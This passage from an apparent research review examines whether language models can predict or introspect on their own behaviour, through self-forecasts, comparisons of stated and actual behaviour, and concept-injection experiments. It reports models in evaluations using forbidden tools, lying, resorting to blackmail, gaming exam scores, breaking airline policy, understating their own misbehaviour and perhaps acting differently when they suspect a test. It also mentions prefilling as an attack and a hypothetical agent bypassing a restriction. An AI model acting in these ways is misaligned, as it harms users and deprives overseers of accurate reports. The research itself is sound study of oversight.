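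GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate answers were, which suggests that a model can sometimes estimate the result of a long deliberation without carrying it out. Naphade and colleagues conclude that it has access to its own long-term behaviour. However, the forecasting prompt included instructions to imagine reasoning step by step and to consider its own biases, which may just have made the model think about the dilemma more carefully. This explanation fits their finding that the forecasting prompt spread Qwen3-32B's attention more evenly over the text, which they suggest led to a broader analysis. Comparing forecasts with immediate answers also cannot establish privileged access by itself, because another model might have forecast the conclusion just as well.

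In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary words. This made it better at predicting its first word, although it had not been trained to make such predictions. We would expect this result if the model predicted its behaviour by simulating itself, but the researchers had restricted its output to the 50 possible words. It could have succeeded by producing the word it had learned to associate with each question, without recognising the task as a prediction.

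### Explanations that help others predict

Some of the best evidence for privileged access comes from experiments in which models explain themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features represent and how changes to their internal activity or input would affect their output. Models explained themselves better than other models could explain them, even when the other model was more capable. But the more another model resembled the one it was explaining, the better it explained that model's features, so similarity may account for some of the advantage.

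Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts its judgement of a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

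(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, it removes a third of the errors, so the gain is one third. Across 18 models, the average gain was between 11% and 37%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The drop in gain ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 models to 4.3 for GPT-5 models.

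The difference was small but consistent across all five model families. An explanation from another model provided about nine tenths of the benefit. The other explanations always came from a different family, so similarity between models in the same family might account for part of the difference. Some of it may also come from the private reasoning that most of these models write before answering, though Gemma models write none and still had a small advantage.

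Apparent privileged access in such comparisons can also come from differences in what the writers knew. *The Quine Test* (2026) measured how faithfully written descriptions of a model reproduce its choices. A model's own description scored 0.904, while another model's description, based on a record of the first model's choices, scored 0.771. But when both models worked from the same kind of record with the same prompt, their descriptions scored 0.852 and 0.846, a difference too small to count as an advantage. The model's original description still scored higher than both, so a record of choices was not a full substitute for asking the model directly.

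### What a cross-prediction test can establish

The result of a cross-prediction test depends on which other model the researchers choose for comparison. If a nearly identical model predicts the first model's behaviour as well as the first model does, Song and colleagues would see no sign of introspection. Someone who thinks the first model does introspect could reply that the other model succeeds only because it works in nearly the same way. A woman may guess her identical twin's mood by asking herself how she would feel, but that does not show that her sister lacks access to her own mood.

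Combining the two designs could help settle this. Researchers could take two near-identical models, A and B, that both predict A's behaviour well, then change A's behaviour and test whether each model's predictions match the new behaviour. If only A's did, similarity would not be a good explanation, provided that both models had received the same information about the change. Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour but did not compare its new forecasts with another model's, and they describe the result as indirect evidence.

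A model may have privileged access even if an experiment finds no advantage. Its behaviour may be so easy to predict from outside that inside information adds nothing, as may have happened when GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would give way. The model may also have information that the question fails to draw out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) frames the privileged access hypothesis as a claim about what models can do "under appropriate elicitation". The hypothesis is therefore difficult to refute, because someone can always blame a failure on the prompt or the training.

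A model that predicts itself better than others can might be simulating its answer, recalling something it learned in training, or monitoring its internal state. Cross-prediction cannot distinguish between these, but experiments that alter internal states directly can come closer to doing so.

Binder and colleagues also point out that the forecasts in their experiments have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know the second character of a model's answer can run the model. A self-forecast would be more useful when a trial run is dangerous or impossible, for example before an agent gets access to customer records. A developer could train the agent to forecast its behaviour in safe cases and hope that its accuracy carries over, but self-prediction training has transferred least reliably to very different tasks.

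The engineer could still ask her agent whether it will bypass a restriction, but she should also give the agent's record to another model and ask it to make the same prediction. If the agent's forecast is no more accurate than the other model's, she has no reason to give it extra weight because it comes from the agent.

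## Comparisons of what models say they would do with what they do

Most of the forecasts in the last section concerned a single reply or the effect of a single edit. But the engineer who asks whether her agent would ever bypass a restriction wants to know how it behaves across many jobs. To study this kind of question, researchers measure how often a model does something in a range of situations and compare those rates with what the model says about itself. In one of the broadest comparisons so far, Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's answers about itself contain very little information about that particular model.

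### How the comparison works

Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations, which are sets of test situations with a rule for scoring behaviour. Three use exam questions to measure how often a model answers correctly, abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. Another compares a model's decisions about loans, jobs and parole for applicants from different demographic groups. Three more measure how often a model uses a forbidden tool under pressure, lies when a prompt pushes it to, and resorts to acts such as blackmail when its goals are threatened.

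The last two evaluations simulate an airline's customer service and come closest to the engineer's question. A customer keeps demanding something that the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a booking. The software would let the agent make the change, so only the agent's restraint prevents a violation. One evaluation counts these violations, and the other how often the agent passes the customer to a human.

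Twelve model entries took part. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the others were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested once with a little reasoning and once with none. For the evaluation in which users disagree with correct answers, the procedure was:

1. Treat each exam subject, such as law or chemistry, as a separate condition.
2. Measure the share of correct answers that the model abandons in each subject.
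3. Use a prediction method to forecast the rate in each subject.
4. Calculate the correlation between the forecast and measured rates. A method that ranks the subjects well scores highly even if its forecasts are all too low.

Some of the fifteen prediction methods involved asking the model about itself, with varying amounts of information about the test. Others involved asking the generic-agent question, having a separate model study the first model's record, or using only other models' answers or behaviour. A method's overall score is its average correlation across all the models and evaluations.

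Measurement noise limits how high these correlations can go. With 20 questions in a subject, a model that truly gives way 30% of the time could easily have a measured rate of 20% or 40%, so even a perfect forecaster would not match the measurements exactly. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect forecaster would get, for every model on every evaluation, and left out cases where it was below about 0.71. They chose the settings for each method on one part of the data, wrote down their expectations, and scored the rest only once.

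### What predicted the models' behaviour

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, shown the same items but asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
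| Other models' answers about themselves on those items, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

Asking a model directly how often it would do something was almost useless for predicting what it did. The models gave much the same answers when asked again, so they were not answering at random. Their answers also resembled one another's. Among the smaller models, self-reports about demographic bias correlated at 0.74 with other models' self-reports but at only 0.35 with the reporting model's own behaviour.

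Models predicted better when they saw the exact items, but their predictions still reached less than a third of the noise ceilings. This improvement did not depend on asking about the model itself, since predictions were slightly better when the question was about a generic agent, though that difference was small enough to be chance.

Other models' answers predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, at +0.35 against +0.24. Part of that gap probably comes from averaging several models' forecasts, which reduces noise. In a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and +0.25 with that of other models. If the models knew much about their own habits, that difference should have been far larger.

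Models also showed no advantage in predicting themselves when they read behavioural records. An outside model had made better use of these records than the models they described, but it might have been a better reader. Blandfort and Pawar therefore gave six models one another's records as well as their own, and the models predicted about equally well from both (+0.24 from their own and +0.25 from others').

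In the final test, models predicted their own exam results hardly any better than those of other models. An early result had suggested that models might have inside information. When they saw exam questions and were asked to predict how another named model would do, their predictions matched their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). They had apparently worked through the questions themselves and attributed the outcome to whichever model the prompt named. This resembles the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed, but a model that does this for any name is not using it as knowledge of itself.

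### Shared behaviour and individual behaviour

The method with the highest figure in the table, +0.53, forecasts a model's behaviour in each condition by averaging how the other models behaved in it, without asking the model anything. It works because models tend to do poorly on the same subjects and to misbehave in the same situations.

It would be unfair to treat +0.53 as a mark that self-forecasts have to reach. The average draws on measurements of other models in the very conditions being predicted, and a model answering a question about itself has no such data. A self-forecast could also score much lower and still be valuable if it captured what makes the model unusual. Blandfort and Pawar use the average to estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular. If r is the average's correlation with a model's behaviour and c is the noise ceiling, the share of reliable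 variation that is specific to the model is

1 − (r/c)².

For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 56%. The share for exam accuracy was about 4%, because models agree closely on which subjects are hard, so we can learn little from a weak self-forecast there. The share for violations of the airline's policy was about 97%. These shares are upper limits, because some of this variation may be impossible for any model to report.

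Self-knowledge would therefore be most useful in the airline evaluation, because other models' behaviour gave no guidance there (−0.09). But the models' own forecasts were hardly better, at +0.01 from a description and +0.11 with the test items. These figures are imprecise because the final test had only seven airline conditions. The models also saw only the opening of each conversation and had to imagine how the customer would keep pushing.

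Blandfort and Pawar tested whether self-forecasts add anything to the outside forecast by measuring how well the self-forecasts predicted the part of a model's behaviour that the other models' average did not explain. Direct self-reports added nothing detectable. Forecasts based on the exact items added a little (correlation +0.12, 95% confidence interval +0.05 to +0.20), mostly on demographic bias and on giving way to users. This might reflect some self-knowledge, but a model could also achieve it by reading the items more carefully than the other models did on average.

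### The flattering shift

Models consistently forecast different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, their forecasts for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their forecasts for themselves were slightly higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this unplanned analysis after seeing the final results, but they had predicted in advance that models would understate their behaviour.

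People similarly overestimate their own generosity and usually predict other people's more accurately. Asking models about a generic agent instead of themselves cut the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but the typical error did not shrink (27 points for the generic question and 25 for the question about the model). On the exam with misleading points, for example, models underestimated their own misbehaviour by only 2 points on average but overestimated other agents' by 31. The engineer therefore still could not treat the answer to the generic question as an accurate rate.

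Models denied a behaviour more strongly when the question made it sound worse. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was asked for a rate from a vague description of that exam, its answers averaged 75%. They fell to zero once the prompt explained that the behaviour meant choosing a wrong answer for points. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a survey technique for sensitive topics, in which respondents say how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones. The technique revealed no hidden self-knowledge. A prompt that used slang and gave a reassurance that models do this all the time drew an informative answer about forbidden tools from one model, but not from the others.

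The wording of the question may explain some of the shift. "Would you?" seems to prompt a statement of policy, such as "I would not", whereas a question about typical agents prompts an estimate of frequency. In an experiment that changed only this part of the question, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about agents in general. Statements of policy could still contain self-knowledge. If they did, and a model gave way unusually often on law questions, for instance, the gap between its answers about itself and about other agents should reflect that. Blandfort and Pawar looked for this pattern in four versions of the experiment and found it in none.

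Models did somewhat better when they only had to say in which of two situations they were more likely to misbehave. Without seeing the test items, their choices correlated with their behaviour at +0.22 on average. A model can answer such a question without stating how often it would misbehave, which may be why this format helped most where models flatly denied misbehaving when asked directly.

### Larger models and further training

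Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that more capable models report their own behaviour more accurately. On the four evaluations where they could compare models fairly, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the three strongest models than for the smaller ones (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17). The true gain could still be several times larger than the overall average correlation of 0.04. Across all twelve entries, self-reports tended to be more accurate in models with better exam results, but the trend was not statistically significant (r = 0.48, p ≈ 0.12).

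When stronger models or extra reasoning improved models' predictions about themselves, they also improved predictions about other agents. Reasoning raised the correlation for GPT-5.5's forecasts from the exact items by 0.06 when the model was asked about itself, and by 0.26 when it was asked about agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four open models, each on its own record, to predict how often they would answer "yes" to various kinds of question. They then tested each model on new kinds, asking it to predict how much its answers depended on whether agreement meant saying "yes" or "no". All four models predicted this much better than before, but the training had also changed how they answered. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour (correlations of 0.95 and 0.85). Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, and its forecasts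 matched both versions about equally well. Llama's behaviour changed most, yet its forecasts matched the new behaviour better than the old (0.93 against 0.74).

Training can also make a model easier to predict from outside. After training, the correlation between Llama's self-reports about demographic bias and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But the correlation for forecasts based on other models' behaviour also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more like them. Part of the apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore probably came from a change in Llama's behaviour.

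Training a model to predict one kind of rate rarely helped it predict others. Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training, in which a model learns to predict a property of its next reply. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, much as Binder and colleagues would expect, but its self-reports about behaviour across situations barely improved (+0.18 before training and +0.19 after).

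The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model may already compute something about its next reply in a single forward pass, so training only has to teach it to report this. No single pass would contain the rate at which the model gives way across hundreds of conversations, so training could teach it facts about particular kinds of situation, but not a general ability to look up the rate. They propose several ways to test this. Three need only the models' answers, but the most direct would look for the rate in a model's internal activity as it answers.

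### What the comparison cannot settle

Every model denied that it would use a forbidden tool under pressure. In the final test, this denial was correct for GPT-5.5, with and without reasoning, and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. None of these models used one in any of the ten conditions. Because their behaviour did not vary, their correlations were undefined, and Blandfort and Pawar left them out. The reported correlations therefore do not reflect these correct predictions. Even so, a denial was uninformative, because models that did use forbidden tools gave the same answer.

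These floor effects were most common among the strongest models. A model might behave well throughout because it is safe, or because it recognises that it is being tested. Such evaluation awareness could also make an accurate forecast look wrong, if a model forecasts how it behaves with real customers but behaves differently when it suspects a test. The experiment had no way to detect this.

The evaluations are also public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them. This should have made self-forecasts easier, which makes their weakness more striking. Of the 13 outcomes that Blandfort and Pawar specified in advance, nine held, one held in part and three did not. One of the three failed because signs of self-knowledge on two evaluations disappeared in the final test.

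Outside forecasts did not always work well either. One method ran each model on newly invented scenarios similar to those in the evaluation and used its behaviour there as the forecast. This was the most expensive method, and its average correlation was only +0.14. But on the blackmail scenarios it reached +0.56, compared with +0.30 for forecasts based on other models' behaviour and +0.19 for direct self-reports. It did worse (+0.27) when the model writing the scenarios had seen the real ones. Those scenarios copied the format of an email inbox but seldom recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave.

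### Agreement within a conversation

Other studies have found much closer agreement between what models say and what they do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on four tasks. They used questionnaires based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts what people will do from their intentions towards a specific act. One item, "I intend to flip cards carefully", refers to the risky card game the model is about to play. For comparison, they used a general personality test, the Big Five, with items such as whether the model sees itself as cautious.

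They ran each model about 54 times on each task, varying the temperature, the system prompt and the approach the questionnaire described, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. They then checked whether the model acted more carefully in the runs where it had stated a stronger intention to be careful. The table shows the correlations when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation and in separate ones.

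| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Giving in to social pressure | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within a conversation, the first three tasks had an average correlation of +0.40, within the usual range for people (about 0.25 to 0.50). Including implicit bias lowered the average to +0.25. The personality test predicted almost nothing.

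Much of this agreement arose because the models could still see their earlier answers. They gave fairly similar answers about social pressure whether or not the task followed, but behaved quite differently under that pressure when the questionnaire was absent. For Qwen 235B, behaviour with and without the questionnaire correlated at −0.96, so it almost reversed. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that discussing an approach led models to adopt it. Likewise, an engineer who asks her agent about restrictions and then starts the job in the same chat may influence how it behaves without learning how it would have behaved otherwise.

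The honesty results are better evidence of a stable link between what models say and what they do, because most of the agreement remained when the conversations were separate. The link was also stable for implicit bias, but it was reversed. Models made more stereotyped associations in the runs where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Someone could use this reversal to make predictions, but only after discovering it from a record of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar reversal in some models, which rated themselves firmest on the subjects where they gave way most.

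Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation across conversations. Detailed personas made the other models' descriptions of themselves more consistent, but their behaviour did not change to match.

These results conflict less with the near-zero self-reports than they seem to. Blandfort and Pawar always measured behaviour separately from the questions and used a different test. A model could state a stronger intention to be careful in some runs and behave more carefully in them, yet fail to predict which exam subjects make it most likely to give way.

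The weak results from personality tests might only mean that human personality traits don't suit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this explanation with 300 new items about typical habits of AI assistants, such as refusing harmless requests. The gap between what models reported and how they behaved remained for every trait except verbosity.

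### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between the preferences people state and the preferences they reveal through their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models in *Alignment Revisited*. For example, they might ask a model whether AI systems should avoid gender stereotypes, then have it choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. Small changes in the situation often led models to depart from the principle they had endorsed. The researchers asked each question in a new chat, because a model that can see its stated principle tends to stay consistent with it.

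Their scenarios were still hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that a choice about an imaginary car accident does not reveal what a model would do in a real one. They gave 20 models a choice of tasks and required each model to start work on the task it chose.

The measured gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflict. A model that must pick the more important value will do so even if it has no preference, which adds noise to its ranking. When the researchers let models answer "equal" or "depends" and ignored those answers, the correlation between stated values and choices rose for many models. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about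 0.2 to 0.7.

The higher figure covers only the comparisons on which a model took a side. Models gave a neutral answer to between 48% and 100% of the questions about values. When they could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, many did so often enough that the correlation fell to around zero or below. "It depends" may well be the most accurate answer a model can give about its values, but nobody can use it to predict what the model will do. Putting a model's own ranking of values in its instructions before the dilemmas did not reliably help, and models in the Claude family followed their stated ranking less closely than before.

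Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found the closest agreement. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* reports their tests of five unnamed models. They took every pair from a list of 72 potential donation recipients and asked each model which of the two it preferred. In separate queries, they asked which of the two a user should donate to. The two resulting rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked lower.

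The queries were separate, so the models could not simply have been repeating an earlier answer. But "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and a model may answer both from the same associations. The agreement was much weaker when the behaviour was less like the question. Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One tended to do worse for preferred recipients, and two showed no clear pattern. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

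Slama and colleagues also did not test whether one model's preferences would have predicted another's advice. Those preferences may well have done so, because models tend to like the same things. When Wang and colleagues let models choose which questions to answer, the typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for question types and about 0.5 to 0.6 for work tasks from different industries. A stated preference can therefore predict a model's choices well even if it reflects only what models in general prefer.

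Medical decisions give a clearer test of whether a model can describe how it chooses. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models how likely a patient was to have an illness and, separately, whether to diagnose it. From many such answers they could work out how heavily a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. In the simplest case, a model should switch to diagnosing the illness at the probability p where the two expected costs are equal:

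p × cost of a missed illness = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

A model that switches at 20% is therefore acting as if a missed illness were four times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues also let models defer the decision and allowed for some randomness in the models' choices. They then asked the models to state these costs directly. All the models struggled to give costs that matched their decisions, even when given a specific patient. Costs inferred from the models' past choices described their behaviour substantially better than the stated costs did.

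## Experiments that test access to internal states and intentions

Comparing a model's answers about itself with its behaviour shows how accurate the answers are, but not what produced them. Researchers can investigate that by changing the internal state of a running model and checking whether its report about itself changes too.

How an AI system arrives at answers about its own behaviour matters for blame as well as for prediction. People usually know what they are about to do, and whether they meant what they just said, without having to observe themselves. If an engineer's AI agent had that kind of knowledge, it could warn her before it opened a password file to bypass a restriction, or tell her afterwards whether the bypass was deliberate. Otherwise, it could only guess from its own commands, as anyone with the log could.

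### Adding a concept to a running model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, altered these numbers directly. His method, concept injection, works as follows:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
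2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average, so that v = h(bread) − average h(other words), where h stands for the activations. The result v is the pattern specific to bread.
3. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and ask whether it notices one.
4. While the model reads the question and answers, replace h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In control trials, leave h alone.

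A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought before writing the word for it, and then named the right concept. The order mattered because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, where nothing was injected, none of the released Claude models reported an injected thought.

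Most trials failed. After an injection of "ocean", Claude said it noticed nothing but added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated Claude's answer. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, Claude wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Claude also needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Even in successful trials, Claude often added details that nobody can check, such as what the thought felt like.

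Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who also worked on the temperature study with Song, repeated the experiment on open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, with no false alarms from either, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 in *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026). These rates don't measure whether the models correctly named the injected concept, which Lindsey's stricter rule also requires. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a search for successes under that rule, which found none in the same Llama model.

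Noticing that a concept has been injected and naming that concept seem to be separate abilities. An injected concept makes a model more likely to mention it in any answer, so the model could name it correctly without examining its own internal state. Noticing the injection is harder to explain this way, because nothing about a concept such as bread suggests the answer "yes, someone has tampered with me".

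### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

Lindsey's most relevant experiment for responsibility concerns text in a model's reply that the model did not generate. Programs that use a language model can often write the start of its reply, which developers call prefilling. Attackers use prefilling to get answers that the model would otherwise refuse to give.

Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in Claude's answer himself with a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

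The model could have reached this answer in two ways. It could have reread the sentence, inferred what it would probably have said, and found that "bread" didn't fit, which another model could also do. Or it could have used what it had computed earlier, when it was about to answer, much as a person remembers what she was going to say. To separate these explanations, Lindsey left the text unchanged and altered the earlier state by adding the pattern for "bread" to the activations for the sentence, before the prefilled word.

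Claude then became more likely to accept the word as its own and invented reasons why the word had come to mind. In one trial, it began to explain why it had said "bread", then rejected its explanation as bizarre and went back to calling the word an accident.

Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words, with controls for simpler explanations:

- Any disturbance might have confused Claude into accepting the word. But adding the matching concept reduced the "accident" answers by more than adding an unrelated one did.
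- The injection might have made Claude favour "bread" at the moment when it answered the question. But adding the concept over the question, after the prefilled word, had no such effect.
- The injection might have overwritten the sentence, so that Claude thought it had read about bread. Lindsey therefore also had Claude copy the sentence out. In a related experiment, it could often report an injected word and still copy the sentence exactly.

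Claude's answer about its intention depended partly on its own earlier internal states, which someone reading the conversation could not see. This experiment comes closest of any here to showing that a model remembers what it was about to say.

However, the injection may have made the sentence seem connected with bread without creating anything like an intention. When Claude worked out again what it would have said, "bread" would then have looked plausible. If the sentence had been about a bakery, Claude might well have accepted the word without any injection. Lindsey accepts that a model could draw on anything between the raw text and a finished plan.

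The experiment also shows that a model can be wrong about its own intentions. Claude never chose "bread", but it claimed responsibility for the word and sometimes gave a confident reason for choosing it. Singh and colleagues point out that people also often make up explanations for their own behaviour. An investigator who asked the engineer's agent whether it had meant to open the password file could therefore get a sincere, detailed answer that was false.

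Noticing an injected thought and judging an intention also seem to rely on different processes. The layer that worked best for noticing injected thoughts had no effect on judging intentions, which depended most on a layer just past the middle of the network. A model that does well on one test may therefore do badly on the other.

In another experiment, Lindsey told Claude to think about aquariums while it copied an unrelated sentence. The aquarium pattern in its activations was stronger than when he told it not to think about aquariums, though some of the pattern appeared in that case too. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on the text. An agent might similarly hold an intention that does not show in its output, though holding one word in mind is much simpler than holding a plan.

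### Whether "yes" means that the model noticed

Without an injection, the correct answer to "Do you detect an injected thought?" is "no", so any disturbance that makes a model less likely to give its usual "no" could look like detection. *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether injections also push open models towards "yes" on unrelated factual questions, and argues that these models do not meet the conditions for introspection. An earlier test of Mistral-22B by Godet found a similar shift for questions such as whether the model believed that 1+1=3.

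Lindsey checked whether Opus 4.1 answered "yes" more often to unrelated questions and found that it did not. But Godet measured the underlying scores for "yes" and "no", which can change a lot without changing the answer, so the results may not conflict.

A comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes an experiment that injects a concept into one of five sentences and asks the model which one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a general bias towards answering "yes" would not help, because the question has no yes-or-no answer. Larger models did better. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also varied the position of the injection, and identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and which position it gives.

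Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found further evidence against a simple bias. For pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detected easily, they injected the difference between the two patterns in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. With a simple bias, if one direction pushed the model towards "yes", the opposite direction should have pushed it towards "no".

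### How a model comes to report an injection

Macar and colleagues also traced how Gemma produces these reports. The model detected 39% of injections across 500 concepts, with no false alarms. The researchers broke its activity down into features, patterns that respond to particular kinds of content, and found a two-stage process. Just after the injected layer, a very large number of features each respond weakly to unusual activity in some direction. Later in the network, other features, called gates, push the model towards answering "no". When the early features respond strongly enough, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes".

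Resetting the gates to their normal values during an injection cut Gemma's detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed values into runs without an injection made Gemma report an injection in up to 25.1% of cases. Gemma's reports therefore depend on a real internal signal, but changing that signal can also produce a false report. Naming the injected concept relied mostly on other parts of the network.

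The ability to detect injections seems to come from a particular kind of training. Before its chat training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without, so its answers did not distinguish between them. In another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Macar and colleagues repeated this stage with several variations. After training on such pairs, the model's detection rate was 14.4 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate. The gap almost disappeared when they shuffled the labels showing which reply was better, and false alarms outnumbered detections when the model only imitated the better replies. The subject of the replies made little difference, so the developers had probably not set out to teach this ability.

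Low detection rates may also partly reflect a reluctance to report internal states, because chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity that drives refusals, Gemma's detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Another team fine-tuned a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections, but this weakened its refusals.

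### An alarm for anything unusual

Singh and colleagues require two things for introspection: privileged access to one's own states and the ability to represent those states as well as use them. They compare the second to a computer program's ability to obtain a description of the values in its memory as well as calculate with them.

A later study found that an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues did not demonstrate that Llama has privileged access to its own activations. The experiment sorted short statements, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", into two groups according to Llama's activations while it read them. After seeing some examples, Llama could predict the group for new statements, as if it were reading its own activations. But a simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well. When an arbitrary pattern of activations defined the groups, so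 that they no longer followed the statements' meaning, Llama did little better than it would have by always choosing the larger group.

An experiment on conflicting beliefs had the same result. Models had to predict how strongly they would hold to a fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France. They chose the right answer out of three 42% to 54% of the time. A classifier given only the key words, "France" and "Rome" in this example, was right 50% to 57% of the time.

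Concept injection requires privileged access, because the text is the same whether or not anyone alters the activations. But a model could succeed by noticing something odd without knowing that the oddity is internal. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and used a strange prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

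Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often reported an injected thought when the text of the prompt had been manipulated instead. When Singh and colleagues offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, Llama still mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. They conclude that Lindsey's test cannot distinguish introspection from a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

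They accept that a model could monitor its own state without knowing what had disturbed it, just as a person may feel dizzy without knowing whether the cause is a fever or wine. They also could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic has access to those models' activations. Even a general alarm could help the engineer by warning her that something had disturbed her agent, but she would still have to find out whether the cause was a hidden instruction in a file or a fault in the model.

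Macar's mechanism does not show that a model represents its own states either. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that reports tampering whenever activations grow too large. Such a rule could be quite accurate without representing anything about itself. Gemma's process is more complicated because it combines weak signals from many directions, but it may still be an elaborate version of the same kind of rule.

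### Judging one's own temperature

The temperature study by Song and colleagues was a reply to Comșa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. A model that wrote a wild sentence, read it and correctly inferred a high temperature would qualify. Song and colleagues also require the process behind the report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less.

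In the experiment, both the subject and the style of a sentence affected the models' answers about whether it was written at a high or low temperature. Three of the four models answered "high" more often for sentences about imaginary creatures than for sentences about elephants. Even when the researchers kept only sentences written at clearly high or clearly low temperatures, the models did no better than chance at judging their own sentences, whether or not they had just written them.

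Temperature is hard to introspect on, though. It affects the choice of token only after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the activations contain no direct record of it. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models can report states that the network does represent, such as an injected concept.

### A year of mixed results

Shiller (2026) repeated many of the concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models for the research group Eleos AI. His post *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026, describes the results as "fairly messy". He also tested explanations that do not involve introspection, and concludes that they can account for much of what looks like access to internal states. The models had also been trained to deny having a mind, which complicated the results further.

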